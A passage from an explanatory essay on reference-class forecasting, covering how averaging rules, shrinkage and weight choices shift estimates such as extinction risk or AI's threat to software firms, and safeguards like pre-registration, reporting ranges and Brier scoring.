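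The averaging rule matters far more here than in the software example. The weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which he calculated from the odds, is about 0.03%. The arithmetic mean is more than 100 times larger because the classes' probabilities differ by a factor of more than 1,000. If only one of the classes applies, the arithmetic mean is the better summary, but it depends almost entirely on the few classes with high rates.

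Those rates depend on choices within each class. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff also divided this figure by the eight living species of great ape, because the other seven caused no such extinctions, and got 6%. Dividing by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. All three numbers come from one historical event, so they shouldn't count as three pieces of evidence. The cases of newspapers, music and film also share a single event.

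For previous inventions, he used mild shrinkage, adding half a failure and half a success to the data. This prevents a class with no failures from giving a probability of zero, but the result depends mainly on how many cases the class contains. No extinctions among seven threatening inventions gives 0.5 / 8, or 6%, and none among 81 gives 0.6%. His estimates for this class cover about the same range. Someone who defines "threatening" more broadly will therefore get a lower risk estimate from the same history.

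Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and advises readers to treat the numbers as a starting point. It is mainly useful for showing why the estimates disagree, since a high estimate relies on the comparison with species and a low one on the comparison with asteroids.

### Can forecasters tune the weights?

One objection to weighting is that forecasters can choose the weights to get the answer they want. With rates of 5%, 15% and 50%, they can produce any forecast between 5% and 50%. Swapping the weights of digital goods and large companies in the worked example raises the forecast from 17% to about 31%, and both versions look equally scientific. Forecasters can also change the result by adding or removing classes. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with its own favourite.

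Forecasters can weight reference classes to get the answer they want. This is a serious objection for forecasts about AI and incumbents, because many forecasters have money at stake. Courtney and colleagues warn executives about the same temptation to choose the analogy that best supports what they already want to do. Freitas-Groff replies to the objection that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their rates is informative even when people disagree about the weights. This is true, but forecasters can still choose the weights after seeing what forecast each choice would produce.

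One safeguard is to write down the classes, weights and outcome before looking up any rates. This is difficult for famous cases such as Kodak but easier for a full list of companies or industries, most of which the forecaster has never studied. Such a list can be quick to compile. According to McKinsey Quarterly, Kalev Sepp, a former American special-forces officer, compiled a class of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours. Freitas-Groff adds another check by publishing his spreadsheet and inviting readers to change the weights.

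Forecasters can also report the range of results that reasonable weights produce. In the worked example, let w be the weight of the digital goods, and divide the rest between large companies and retail in the same proportions as before. The forecast is then

w × 50% + (1 − w) × 8.75%

| Weight of digital goods | Chance of losing half |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 25% |

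This range is often sufficient for a decision. A lender who will accept a risk of up to 30% can lend at any of these weights. One who will accept no more than 20% has to decide whether to give the digital goods a weight above 0.27, which is a narrower question than whether AI will destroy software companies. The true range is wider, because this one leaves out the uncertainty in the rates.

The strongest check is to score the forecasts against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With enough past forecasts, a forecaster can choose the weights from these scores instead of by judgement. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines the forecasts of several AI models using weights learned from how earlier forecasts turned out.

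Scoring takes many cases, however. Suppose the true chance is 17% and a rival forecaster always predicts 30%. The number of independent forecasts needed before the difference in their average scores is twice its standard error is roughly

n = 16 × 0.17 × 0.83 / (0.30 − 0.17)²

or about 134. Nobody will have 134 independent ten-year forecasts about AI and incumbents in time to use them. Forecasters could instead predict the next year's revenue for a few hundred software, publishing and education companies, using the same classes and weights, and compare the scores every year. The companies' results would be correlated, though, and a set of weights that predicts one year well could still be wrong about ten.
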